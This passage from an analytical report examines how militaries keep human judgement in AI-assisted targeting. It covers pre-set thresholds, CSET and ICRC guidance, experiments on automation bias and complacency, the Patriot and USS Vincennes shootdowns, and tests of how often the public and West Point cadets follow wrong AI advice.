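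Kahn and colleagues offer their correction tentatively, in a footnote that cites one source from 2024, and they note that the controversy lies outside their subject. The correction also concerns a somewhat different question, how much doubt the commanders allowed, whereas the early reports concerned how long an operator looked at each case. Both could be true, since an army can set a low standard of confidence and review cases quickly. An army could also review each case for an hour and still strike many civilians if its rules let operators approve a target on weak evidence.

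If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important judgement came before any operator saw a name. Records of how long each review lasted would not show whether that judgement was good.

### Judgement fixed in advance

A program scores vehicles near the front from 0 to 100 according to how closely they resemble military ones. Tests in the area give these invented results:

| | Vehicles | Military | Civilian |
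|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of 90 or more** | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| **Score of 70 or more** | 90 | 72 | 18 |

Deciding which vehicles to attack is an unstructured problem until the commander sets a threshold, because someone has to weigh missing military vehicles against killing civilians. Once the commander sets the threshold at 70, the question becomes whether a vehicle's score is at least 70, which a program can answer.

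Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 adds 50 vehicles, of which 16 (32%) are civilian. The commander may think of this as accepting that one vehicle in five will be civilian, since 18 of the 90 vehicles that now pass are. An officer who later receives a vehicle with a score of 74 sees that it has passed, and may not know that about one in three vehicles scoring between 70 and 90 is civilian.

A list can serve the same purpose as a threshold. For example, an order to attack any rocket launcher within range of the bridge establishes in advance the military value of every such launcher the brigade finds. A time limit can determine what happens if nobody answers, as at level 6, or how old the evidence may be. A rule could, for instance, cancel an attack if the last sighting is more than 20 minutes old.

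A limit on civilian deaths is harder to justify as a substitute for judgement. The brigade might let a battalion commander approve attacks with no expected civilian deaths, reserve those with one or two for the brigade commander, and send the rest to the division. This is a sensible way to decide who reviews an attack, but it can't establish that the attack is proportionate, because two deaths might be excessive for destroying one supply lorry but not for destroying a launcher aimed at the bridge. The ICRC insists that technical indicators can never replace the legal judgement.

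When the commander sets the threshold, the commander makes most of the judgement, and the officer who approves each attack decides only the exceptions. If the staff keep the software's default setting, a developer has in effect decided how many civilian vehicles the brigade may hit. The developer has no authority to decide this, and under Army doctrine the commander is still accountable for the result.

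Commanders have good reasons to fix such judgements beforehand. The commander can consult lawyers and intelligence officers, knows what the division needs, and has hours to think, while a tired lieutenant on the night shift may have two minutes. A written threshold also keeps decisions consistent across similar cases and gives investigators a record to examine. Rules of engagement already work this way without computers. Rules can protect civilians as well as endanger them. If the American database had required a yearly recheck of each site to keep it on a target list, someone might have noticed the playground at Minab.

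Critics object that the later approval becomes a formality. Holland Michel warns that a person's role could shrink to accepting or rejecting a finished plan, and the ICRC calls the danger a "rubber stamp". The commander set the threshold without seeing the farmhouse, and the lieutenant, who can see it, may assume that the commander has already decided what risk is acceptable. Each may rely on the other to have considered the civilians, although both decisions will be recorded as human ones. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises the related worry that armed forces may give up human consideration for speed as such tools become normal.

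A threshold can also become outdated when conditions change. If the harvest starts and three times as many farm lorries use the roads, the program will flag about 54 civilian vehicles along with the 72 military ones. The civilian share of flagged vehicles then rises from the 20% the commander accepted to 43%.

The argument for fixed rules holds only if somebody notices that the harvest has changed the traffic. The lieutenant may be the first to see it, so her approval is worth keeping if it gives her time to look at more than the score and if she can refuse without having to prove the program wrong. If she can do neither, the only human judgement left is the commander's, which is based on last month's traffic.

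### Advice from CSET and the ICRC

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recommends that commanders decide beforehand when, where and in what context their forces may use an AI decision-support system. It also wants forces to be ready to change the settings when conditions or the tolerance for risk change, a step missing from the harvest example.

Scope concerns whether the staff know what the system is for. A classifier may fail in conditions that differ from its training data, such as snow when the training pictures were taken in summer. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can predict where a shell will land much better than whether the launcher's crew will fire tonight, and no amount of data completely removes uncertainty about what an enemy will do.

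A program's recommendations also depend on its data. Commanders struggle to get accurate information even about their own forces, and an enemy will try to deceive their sensors. Data on combat are also scarce. A program may have been given thousands of examples of lorries but only a few of launchers parked beside farmhouses, in which case an intelligence officer who knows the area may be better at recognising the launchers.

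In its third consideration, human-machine interaction, CSET treats the person and the program as one system. Language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. Users may favour an answer that fits what they already believe, and an organisation that finds a tool easy to use may make decisions hastily and with too few people involved. CSET recommends examining and qualifying the operators involved in lethal operations, recertifying units regularly, appointing an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and recording errors and harm.

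The ICRC is more concerned with how machine learning affects a person's ability to check an output. It describes older rule-based systems as easier to explain than learned ones, but less useful where nobody can write down the relevant factors. It also says that rule-based systems always give the same output for the same input, whereas learned systems work on probability. This second contrast is a little misleading, since a trained classifier will usually also give the same score to the same picture every time. The more important difference, which the ICRC also mentions, is that a learned system forms its own assumptions, so an officer has no rule to look up for a score of 74.

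The ICRC adds that machine-learning systems are more likely to fail in ways that testing did not reveal, and that one error can spread through every later function. It also fears that bias in the data could endanger particular civilians, such as police officers who carry weapons lawfully.

CSET and the ICRC both accept that decision-support systems can help a commander, and neither calls for a ban. Both warn that training data may not match the battlefield, that enemies will deceive the system and that users may trust it too much, so both want users to be trained in a system's limits. They also agree that human judgement has to remain, CSET mainly because the enemy's behaviour is uncertain and the ICRC mainly because the law places the duty on people. The ICRC's reason would still apply if a program could predict the enemy perfectly.

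CSET's measures mostly take effect before or after an operation, so a well-trained officer in a certified unit could still have only 30 seconds to decide about the farmhouse. The ICRC emphasises the need for enough time to deliberate during the decisions themselves. It notes that armed forces have recognised "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

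The ICRC also recommends that users be able to check an output against another source, because relying on only one system is unlikely to meet the legal duty to assess the available information. According to Bloomberg, the analyst's observations from 2019 were such a source for Minab. Extra time would have helped the staff only if they had known to look in the other system.

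## Complacency and automation bias in experiments

If some staff did rely on Maven to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab strike, they may have been complacent, meaning they checked an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warranted. Automation bias, a related problem, means giving an automated cue or recommendation too much weight instead of searching for information oneself.

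Researchers usually count two kinds of error, omission and commission. Suppose that a program monitors drone video and alerts an officer to rocket launchers. The officer makes an omission error if she misses a plainly visible launcher because the program did not flag it. She makes a commission error if the program labels a milk lorry as a launcher and she orders an attack, even though the video shows people unloading churns.

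Complacency is a poor explanation when operators miss a problem that their displays could not have shown. In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the reactor overheated. Cummings and colleagues note that nothing in the control room indicated that the valve was open, and that no instrument showed the level of coolant in the core.

### When relying on an aid makes sense

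In an invented example, a brigade's staff have to classify 1,000 vehicles as military or civilian. Working alone, they get 200 wrong. A program gets 50 wrong, so if they accept all its answers they make 150 fewer mistakes. Then the enemy starts moving ammunition in civilian lorries. Working alone, the staff would still get 200 wrong, because they can see how low the lorries sit on the road. The program now gets 300 wrong, so if they accept all its answers they make 100 more mistakes than they would alone.

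The staff relied on the aid in both periods, and this was sensible in the first. Relying on an aid is therefore not a bias in itself. Whether it does harm depends on how accurate the aid is compared with the person, which can change without notice.

It helps to look at the cases where the staff and the program would disagree. If their mistakes are independent, the numbers are:

| | Before the change | After the change |
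|---|---|---|
| **Staff right, program wrong** | 40 | 240 |
| **Program right, staff wrong** | 190 | 140 |
| **Both wrong** | 10 | 60 |

Before the change, the program is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements. A staff that overruled it every time would make 200 mistakes instead of 50. Rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgement is called algorithm aversion. After the change, the staff are right in 240 of 380 disagreements.

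The rise from 230 disagreements to 380 is a warning that something has changed, but the staff can notice it only if they form their own view of at least some vehicles. Staff who accept every answer without looking never disagree with the program.

How much checking is warranted also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a thorough check takes two minutes and always finds the right answer. Checking all 1,000 vehicles then takes about 33 hours, which works out to 40 minutes for each mistake found before the change, and less than seven after it. Forty minutes is a long time to spend finding a wrong symbol on a training map, but very little if the vehicle might be a bus full of people and the next step is an attack.

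### Attention as a common source

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model that explains them through attention. They found that complacency occurs when a person does several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

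The officer watching for launchers may also be answering the radio and updating a map. Each correct alert from the program gives her a little less reason to check the video herself, while radio calls keep coming in. The resulting shortage of attention can lead to two kinds of error. If the program misses a real launcher, she can miss it too because she isn't looking. If it wrongly flags a milk lorry, she may approve the attack without examining the picture, or see the milk churns without realising that they mean the vehicle isn't a launcher.

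Complacency and automation bias should get worse when an operator has more to supervise. Cummings and colleagues describe a 2004 simulation in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. With 16, they performed significantly worse and knew less about the situation, whether events came slowly or quickly. The simulation measured overload rather than automation bias, but an overloaded operator has little attention left for checking advice.

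Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that complacency often seems the natural explanation for these errors when the real cause is a more complicated process of deciding under uncertainty. They say that how a person uses a computer's help depends on the details of the case, the person's skills and the design of the program. Telling people to pay attention won't prevent these errors if they were already paying attention and misjudged what they saw.

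*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two other accounts of automation bias, one as a mental shortcut and the other as too much trust in the machine. Accurate figures on the program's mistakes should reduce excessive trust, but people who take the advice to save effort may keep doing so even when they know the figures.

### Missed events and wrong directives

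The best-known experiment on both errors is in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students carried out simulated flight tasks. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge went into its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. There were 100 of these events over eight sessions.

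Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It was right about 88 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. The average numbers of correct responses were:

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events where the aid was right** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
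| **6 events it failed to announce** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| **6 events with a wrong directive** | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 comes from subtracting the other two unaided figures from the total.)

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. On average, each student with the aid also followed 65% of its six wrong directives, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

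Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave about five more correct responses than those without it. They gained 11 where the aid was right and lost six where it was wrong or silent. According to the published abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. At those rates, the aid would no longer increase the number of correct responses once it failed on about one event in five. This is a rough estimate, partly because people would probably use the aid differently if it failed that often.

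A student who never looked at the gauges and always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, almost exactly what the aided group averaged. In principle, someone who used the aid as a reminder and the gauges as a check could have scored close to 100. So the students got much of the benefit of the aid, but having a person there as well added almost nothing.

The students guessed that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating the aid doesn't explain this result. A stronger clue is that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Students who had the aid found the session just as difficult as those without it and were no better at following the target, so it didn't noticeably lighten the work.

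The students had only course credit at stake, so they had far less reason to check than an officer approving an attack. They also had to check quickly, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Skitka's figures are good evidence that the two errors occur and that an aid can cause them, but not of how often a brigade's staff would make them.

Skitka then tested some remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directives made no difference, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must verify each one. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong directives, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. This teaching had no effect on omission errors.

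Adding a second person made no difference to either error. This may be partly because the experimenters gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems as a stand-in for other duties. But a second officer in a headquarters also has other duties, so the result suggests that requiring two officers to sign off on a target may not ensure that both check it.

Wrong advice from an automated aid may be more dangerous than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first time an aid failed after a long run of correct advice. Wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who get no advice still have to produce an answer and may look for evidence, whereas those who get wrong advice can accept it without looking for any.

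### Pilots and a poor route

Airline pilots have much more experience with their task than students have with a simulation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave a program for rerouting aircraft around bad weather to 30 pilots who had flown an average of 9,300 hours for airlines.

Ten pilots sketched each route themselves, one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also displayed its own route as soon as it found a problem with the original.

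In the hardest case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested a poor route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together. The computer showed this route automatically to ten pilots, and four of them chose it. So did three of the ten who could ask the computer for a route, but only one of the ten who had to sketch their own.

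Layton and colleagues reject blind deference as an explanation for this. Nine of the ten pilots who were automatically shown the computer's route went on to work out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch. Several pilots in the first group drew up the better western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then chose the computer's route without considering whether the storms beside it might spread. One pilot said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

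The difference between four pilots and one is also quite likely to be chance. If five of the 20 pilots would have chosen the poor route with either version, random assignment would split them four to one or more unevenly about 30% of the time. The case is more useful for showing how an experienced person can end up with bad advice after looking at alternatives than for estimating how often this happens.

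The evidence that advice reduced exploration is clearer in an easier case, where every pilot flew north of a storm. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, and only two worked out more than one specific route. Of the ten who sketched their own, six worked out several, and six chose to stay farther from the storm. To draw a sensible route, the pilots who sketched had to zoom in on a point where one leg passed close to the forecast storm, which made them wonder whether the forecast was right. The others mostly saw the whole route on a national map, where it looked fine. The researchers failed to predict this difference because they hadn't thought about the uncertainty in that forecast either.

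But making people do the work by hand has drawbacks. In another case, strong headwinds made the route south of a storm about eight minutes slower and increased fuel use by 3%. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes chose it, three of them without looking at the wind. Of the 20 pilots who had more help from the computer, 19 went north. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than he would have on the western route.

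The same flight shows a risk in a remedy that designers often suggest, in which the program filters the options and the person ranks them. A filter hides every option that fails its test, so the choice of limits matters a great deal. The computer produced the dangerous eastern route when the limits were no turbulence and no rain, and the western one when a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain. The stricter limits, though seemingly safer, removed the better route because the program did not account for how wrong the forecast might be. A headquarters that filtered its courses of action by expected losses could make the same mistake if its estimate of losses was doubtful.

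### Changing what the program displays

Designers can also have the program describe a situation without recommending what to do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested this with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that gave information about the ice, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

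Accurate information from either display helped pilots. When the information was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A wrong status display also did harm, but pilots who use one have to work out what to do themselves, and in doing so may notice that the description doesn't match how the aircraft is handling.

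Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Because no aid is, this would rule out command displays in almost every headquarters, which may be too strict. In an invented example, pilots with a command display handle 95% of cases well when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong, compared with 90% and 60% for pilots with a status display. The command display then gives better results on average if the aid is right more than 80% of the time. The status display is still the safer choice if a single bad failure would outweigh many small gains, or if nobody knows how accurate the aid will be against a new enemy.

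A military program could display a vehicle's position, its movements over the past day and the date of the last picture, without the word "attack". The officer would have more to read, and under missile attack she might not have time. Designers face a similar choice with a language model, which can summarise the reports or recommend a plan.

Showing the program's confidence in each answer could help staff choose which answers to check, and Wickens and colleagues suggest displaying low confidence. In the example of the 1,000 vehicles, suppose that 30 of the program's 50 mistakes are among the 100 answers with the lowest confidence. Staff would find 30 mistakes by checking those 100 answers, compared with about five by checking 100 at random.

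This works only as long as the program is unsure about the vehicles it gets wrong. When the enemy starts using civilian lorries, the program may be confident that they are harmless, because they look exactly like the harmless lorries in its training data. The staff could then check the wrong vehicles and feel safer for having checked. Even before the enemy makes this change, 20 of the 900 answers without a warning are wrong, and people may look at those 900 less than they did before the program gave warnings.

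Staff can counter complacency by sometimes doing the task themselves. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that returning control to the person from time to time can prevent complacency, and a computer model of attention reproduces this effect. Cummings and colleagues give the example of turning the automation off for a set period once an hour.

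If the brigade classified 100 of the 1,000 vehicles by hand, it would make about 20 mistakes on them instead of five while the program is working well. It could avoid most of these extra mistakes by having an officer record her own answer before comparing it with the program's. She would expect about 23 disagreements per 100 vehicles before the enemy's change and 38 after it. Chance alone could move the number by several either way, so one batch might not be enough to reveal the change, but two or three batches in a row with nearly 40 disagreements would be strong evidence of it. This check takes officers' time, and a busy headquarters may drop it just when the enemy is changing its methods.

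A program could also criticise the user's plan instead of proposing one, as Woods and Andriole wanted. Layton and colleagues similarly recommend alerts that stop a pilot from overlooking critical data. An alert about headwinds would probably have helped the three pilots who flew south without looking at the wind. On the flight to San Antonio, a program that criticised plans might have had no effect or made matters worse. If it treated the forecast as certain, as the route finder did, it would not have flagged the eastern route and might have warned about turbulence on the western one. None of the three versions criticised the pilots' plans, so the experiment doesn't show how pilots would have responded to criticism.

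### Whether each effect has its own kind of problem

A headquarters probably cannot use the old division between structured and unstructured problems to decide whether to guard against complacency or automation bias. Both may occur with reliable systems that do routine work, such as watching gauges, and with advice on open problems, such as where to attack.

This makes some sense, because people have more reason to stop watching a system that has worked for months. They are also more easily misled by a recommendation when they have no gauge to check it against. The computer's poor route past the storms was hard to reject partly because a pilot had to weigh turbulence, fuel and an uncertain forecast.

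But Skitka's students made both kinds of error on a highly structured task, in the same sessions, with the same gauges and the same aid. The kind of error depended on whether the aid stayed silent or gave a wrong directive. Wickens and colleagues also produced both effects by varying how an aid failed. The flight to San Antonio was a more open problem. Pilots who saw the computer's advice first explored more than the others, but four of them still made a poor choice.

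Complacency can also affect work on unstructured problems. A staff planning a river crossing may rely on a program to warn them if two battalions need the same road, and stop checking the road schedule. If the program misses a conflict, the staff make an omission error on a structured part of an unstructured problem. Cummings and colleagues also list "complacency and boredom" among the problems of systems with too little automation, so complacency is not limited to highly automated systems.

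A better guide is to consider what would happen if each output were missing or wrong. Staff need some way to notice a missing alert, such as occasionally checking the raw video. They also need to have seen enough of the evidence behind a recommendation to be able to disagree with it. Most headquarters systems will need both precautions.

### Problems without a right answer

Researchers can count omission and commission errors only if they know what the person should have done. Skitka knew whether each gauge was in the red zone, and Sarter and Schroeder knew whether the information about the ice was accurate. Almost all the evidence on these errors therefore comes from tasks that are structured, at least in how they are scored.

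Layton and colleagues' last case had no such standard. On a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, pilots could pass north or south of an isolated storm. The northern route was three minutes quicker and used 368 pounds (167 kg) less fuel, but the storm was moving slowly north-east and might grow without much warning. Ten of the 30 pilots went south, and the researchers considered both choices acceptable.

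When the computer automatically suggested a northern route, seven of ten pilots took it, compared with five in each of the other groups. The difference is too small to be reliable, and even a reliable difference would not show that any pilot had made a mistake. The extra pilots who went north might have given the suggestion too much weight, or it might have drawn their attention to a saving they thought was worth the risk. Layton and colleagues suggest that pilots' choices may differ because of their understanding of storms, the value they place on safety and fuel, or their training.

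This difficulty is greater when a commander is deciding whether to attack. If the program recommends an attack and he orders one, neither the result nor a panel of experienced officers would reliably show whether he relied too much on the program.

Researchers can still test the parts of the problem that do have an answer. For example, they could give staffs a recommended plan that sends tanks over a bridge, along with an engineer's report that lists the bridge as destroyed. The number of staffs that approve the plan without objecting would be a fair measure of commission errors, even though nobody could say whether attacking was right. It would probably underestimate how often staffs make such errors, because a destroyed bridge is easier to notice than a doubtful assumption about what the enemy wants.

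Researchers could also measure how much a recommendation changes people's choices without knowing which choice is better. In a hypothetical trial, 100 staffs plan the same river crossing, and the program recommends one of two reasonable plans to each at random, either crossing upstream or using the bridge. If 35 of 50 staffs choose the upstream crossing when the program recommends it, but only 22 of 50 choose it when the program recommends the bridge, the recommendation has changed the choice of about a quarter of them.

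The result would show that the program influenced the staffs, but not necessarily that they were biased. They wouldn't know about the coin, and if the program had a good record, they would have some reason to follow its advice. In a stronger test, the experimenters would truthfully tell half of the staffs that the program had never been tested on a problem like this one. If those staffs followed it as often as the others did, they would be giving its advice more weight than the evidence justified.

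It's hard to predict from the existing experiments how large these effects would be for a commander. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, wrong information did the most harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Unstructured problems are often unfamiliar too, so a commander might be more vulnerable than a pilot watching a gauge. But a commander usually has more than ten seconds to decide, a staff to argue with and strong reasons to care about the result. Skitka's figure of 65% therefore can't be treated as either a lower or an upper bound for such decisions.

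The planted bridge would not help researchers study advice about values, such as how many casualties taking the far bank is worth. They could instead ask the commander to write down his own casualty limit before he sees the program's, then record how much he changes it. He might change it for a good reason, such as a consideration he had forgotten, so they would also need to ask him why.

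## Patriot, the Vincennes and tests with military personnel

Most experiments on automation bias tested students or airline pilots at a simulator, where mistakes could not kill anyone. Military crews have faced similar choices with real missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a U.S. Army battery fired a Patriot air-defence missile at a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. In April another Patriot killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter bombed a radar in response.

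Some later papers date these events to 2004, probably because several official findings came out that year. In a statement to Parliament in May 2004, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) gave the correct date for the Tornado incident.

### What the Patriot crew saw

The fullest official account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises an RAF board of inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, as it began to descend. The symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether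 to fire, and did so.

The computer had classified the Tornado by its flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, and a friendly aircraft descending towards its base could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

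The transponder had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit might not display. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it.

The crew's query therefore added less evidence than it seemed to, because the transponder's silence had already helped to produce the missile symbol that it then appeared to confirm. Woods had warned about redundant checks of this kind.

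The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. FlightGlobal reported that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. FlightGlobal called the operators "newly trained", while the Ministry of Defence called them "fully trained". Both descriptions may be right, since the board criticised the content of the training, which had concentrated on generic threats and not on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms. The training had also taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

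Much less detail is available on the Hornet. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile. The three posts could easily have shared one error if they were looking at similar radar tracks and applying similar criteria.

### Whether automation bias explains the shootings

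Patriot has become a standard example of automation bias. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, where an operator had to confirm each engagement, and the operator confirmed a wrong identification. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) quote a researcher who concluded that the operators trusted the automation uncritically and in effect handed control to it.

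The Tornado case fits this description only in part, because a commission error requires contrary evidence to be available, and this crew had almost none. The board thought that a better view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and waiting might have killed them if the missile had been real.

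U.S. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The excessive trust was mostly built into those procedures. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. In their 2026 study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues distinguish this kind of trust from operator bias. If leaders write procedures that direct operators to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with those leaders, and an operator who follows the procedures need not be biased.

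The main American review came from the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. SpaceNews reported that the board blamed too much autonomy, poor systems for telling friend from enemy, and a failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The board also criticized the displays, the software and the operating rules, which it thought did not suit the mission. It attributed the shootings to a series of human and mechanical failures. In the Tornado shooting, the broad criteria, the silent transponder and the missing communications seem to explain more than the Patriot crew's state of mind does. The crew's training also matters, because it gave them little reason to doubt the symbol.

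Patriot's record may also have misled people. It appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, which was a good reason to trust its reports of ballistic missiles but a much weaker reason to trust its warnings of anti-radiation missiles. The Army's own briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), says that crews had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied". Patriot's reliability had been in considerable doubt long before 2003, however, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004).

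### The USS Vincennes

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

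According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. If so, the error was the crew's rather than the system's, which makes the Vincennes nearly the reverse of the Tornado case.

The claim that Aegis identified an airliner needs more caution than it usually gets. Kahn and colleagues repeat it, but they cite the CSET study, with which they share an author, so their paper is not independent confirmation. Nor is the claim a finding of the Navy's own investigation. The CSET study's description of Aegis also gives some reason for doubt. Aegis can sort radar tracks by location, speed, course and transponder signals, but the labels the study lists are "friend", "unknown" and "hostile", none of which means "airliner". It is safer to say that the system held data that pointed to an airliner,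 such as the rising altitude, and that people still had to draw the conclusion.

The CSET study says that the crew did not seem to recognise the correct information, whereas the 2026 paper says that they rejected it. It was algorithm aversion only if they noticed the information and rejected it. If they misread an altitude, they needed a clearer display. An officer who sees only 9,000 feet on a screen has to remember the previous figure to know that an aircraft is climbing, but an upward arrow would show him at once. If they saw the correct information and didn't believe it, they needed a better sense of when to trust the system, and an arrow might not have helped.

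Stress could produce either mistake. A crew who expect an attack may see what they expect, or may explain away whatever doesn't fit.

### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Because the two systems can do much the same things, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use them to study how an organisation shapes the way people use automation. Both systems can leave identification to people or do it automatically, pick out threats for people to engage, and fire without human action, although a person can stop them.

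The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically, partly because ballistic missiles arrive so fast. Critics said its training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned them that the transponder equipment might well be faulty.

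The comparison shows that people can have very different jobs when they use the same kind of machine, but it explains the shootings less well. The Navy manual dates from three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show how that crew had trained, and the Navy may have written its warnings partly in response to the incident. There are also very few incidents to compare. To say which approach is safer, researchers would need to know how many aircraft each system tracked near a fight, how often crews misidentified one, and how many real attacks they stopped.

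The same manual also complicates the contrast between an Army that trusted machines and a Navy that trusted people. It tells sailors to have as many air units as possible look at a contact that doesn't answer. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume that the contact is an enemy, so a Navy crew with one minute to decide might also have fired at the Tornado.

### An experiment with 9,000 adults

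Inquiries can explain particular accidents but can't measure how readily people in general follow wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tried to measure this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Each participant had to decide whether a picture showed one of their own country's military aircraft or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features partly or completely hidden. After answering, they usually got advice from a "team member", described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The experimenters also described the adviser as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. They randomly made the advice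 right or wrong, regardless of the description. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. In a control condition, they got no advice and could not change their answer.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. How often they did so with AI advice depended on their background in AI, a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the lowest scores switched 20% of the time, those with somewhat higher scores 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. They take this to mean that a little learning makes people overconfident in AI and that more learning corrects the overconfidence.

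That may be true, but the upper end of the curve is based on fairly few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. Also, switching measures reliance rather than bias, because the advice was sometimes right.

The task was also harder than it looks. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time. This is sensible, because a person who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to an adviser's.

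### The West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains U.S. Army officers. They compared them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results were:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice rounds correct** | 52% | 77% |
| **Changed their answer after advice** | 23% | 14% |
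| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice** | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| **Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong** | 18.2% | 8.3% |

(The last row shows estimates that adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice score.)

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the matched public sample. The cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it was more accurate than people, whereas the public tended to agree.

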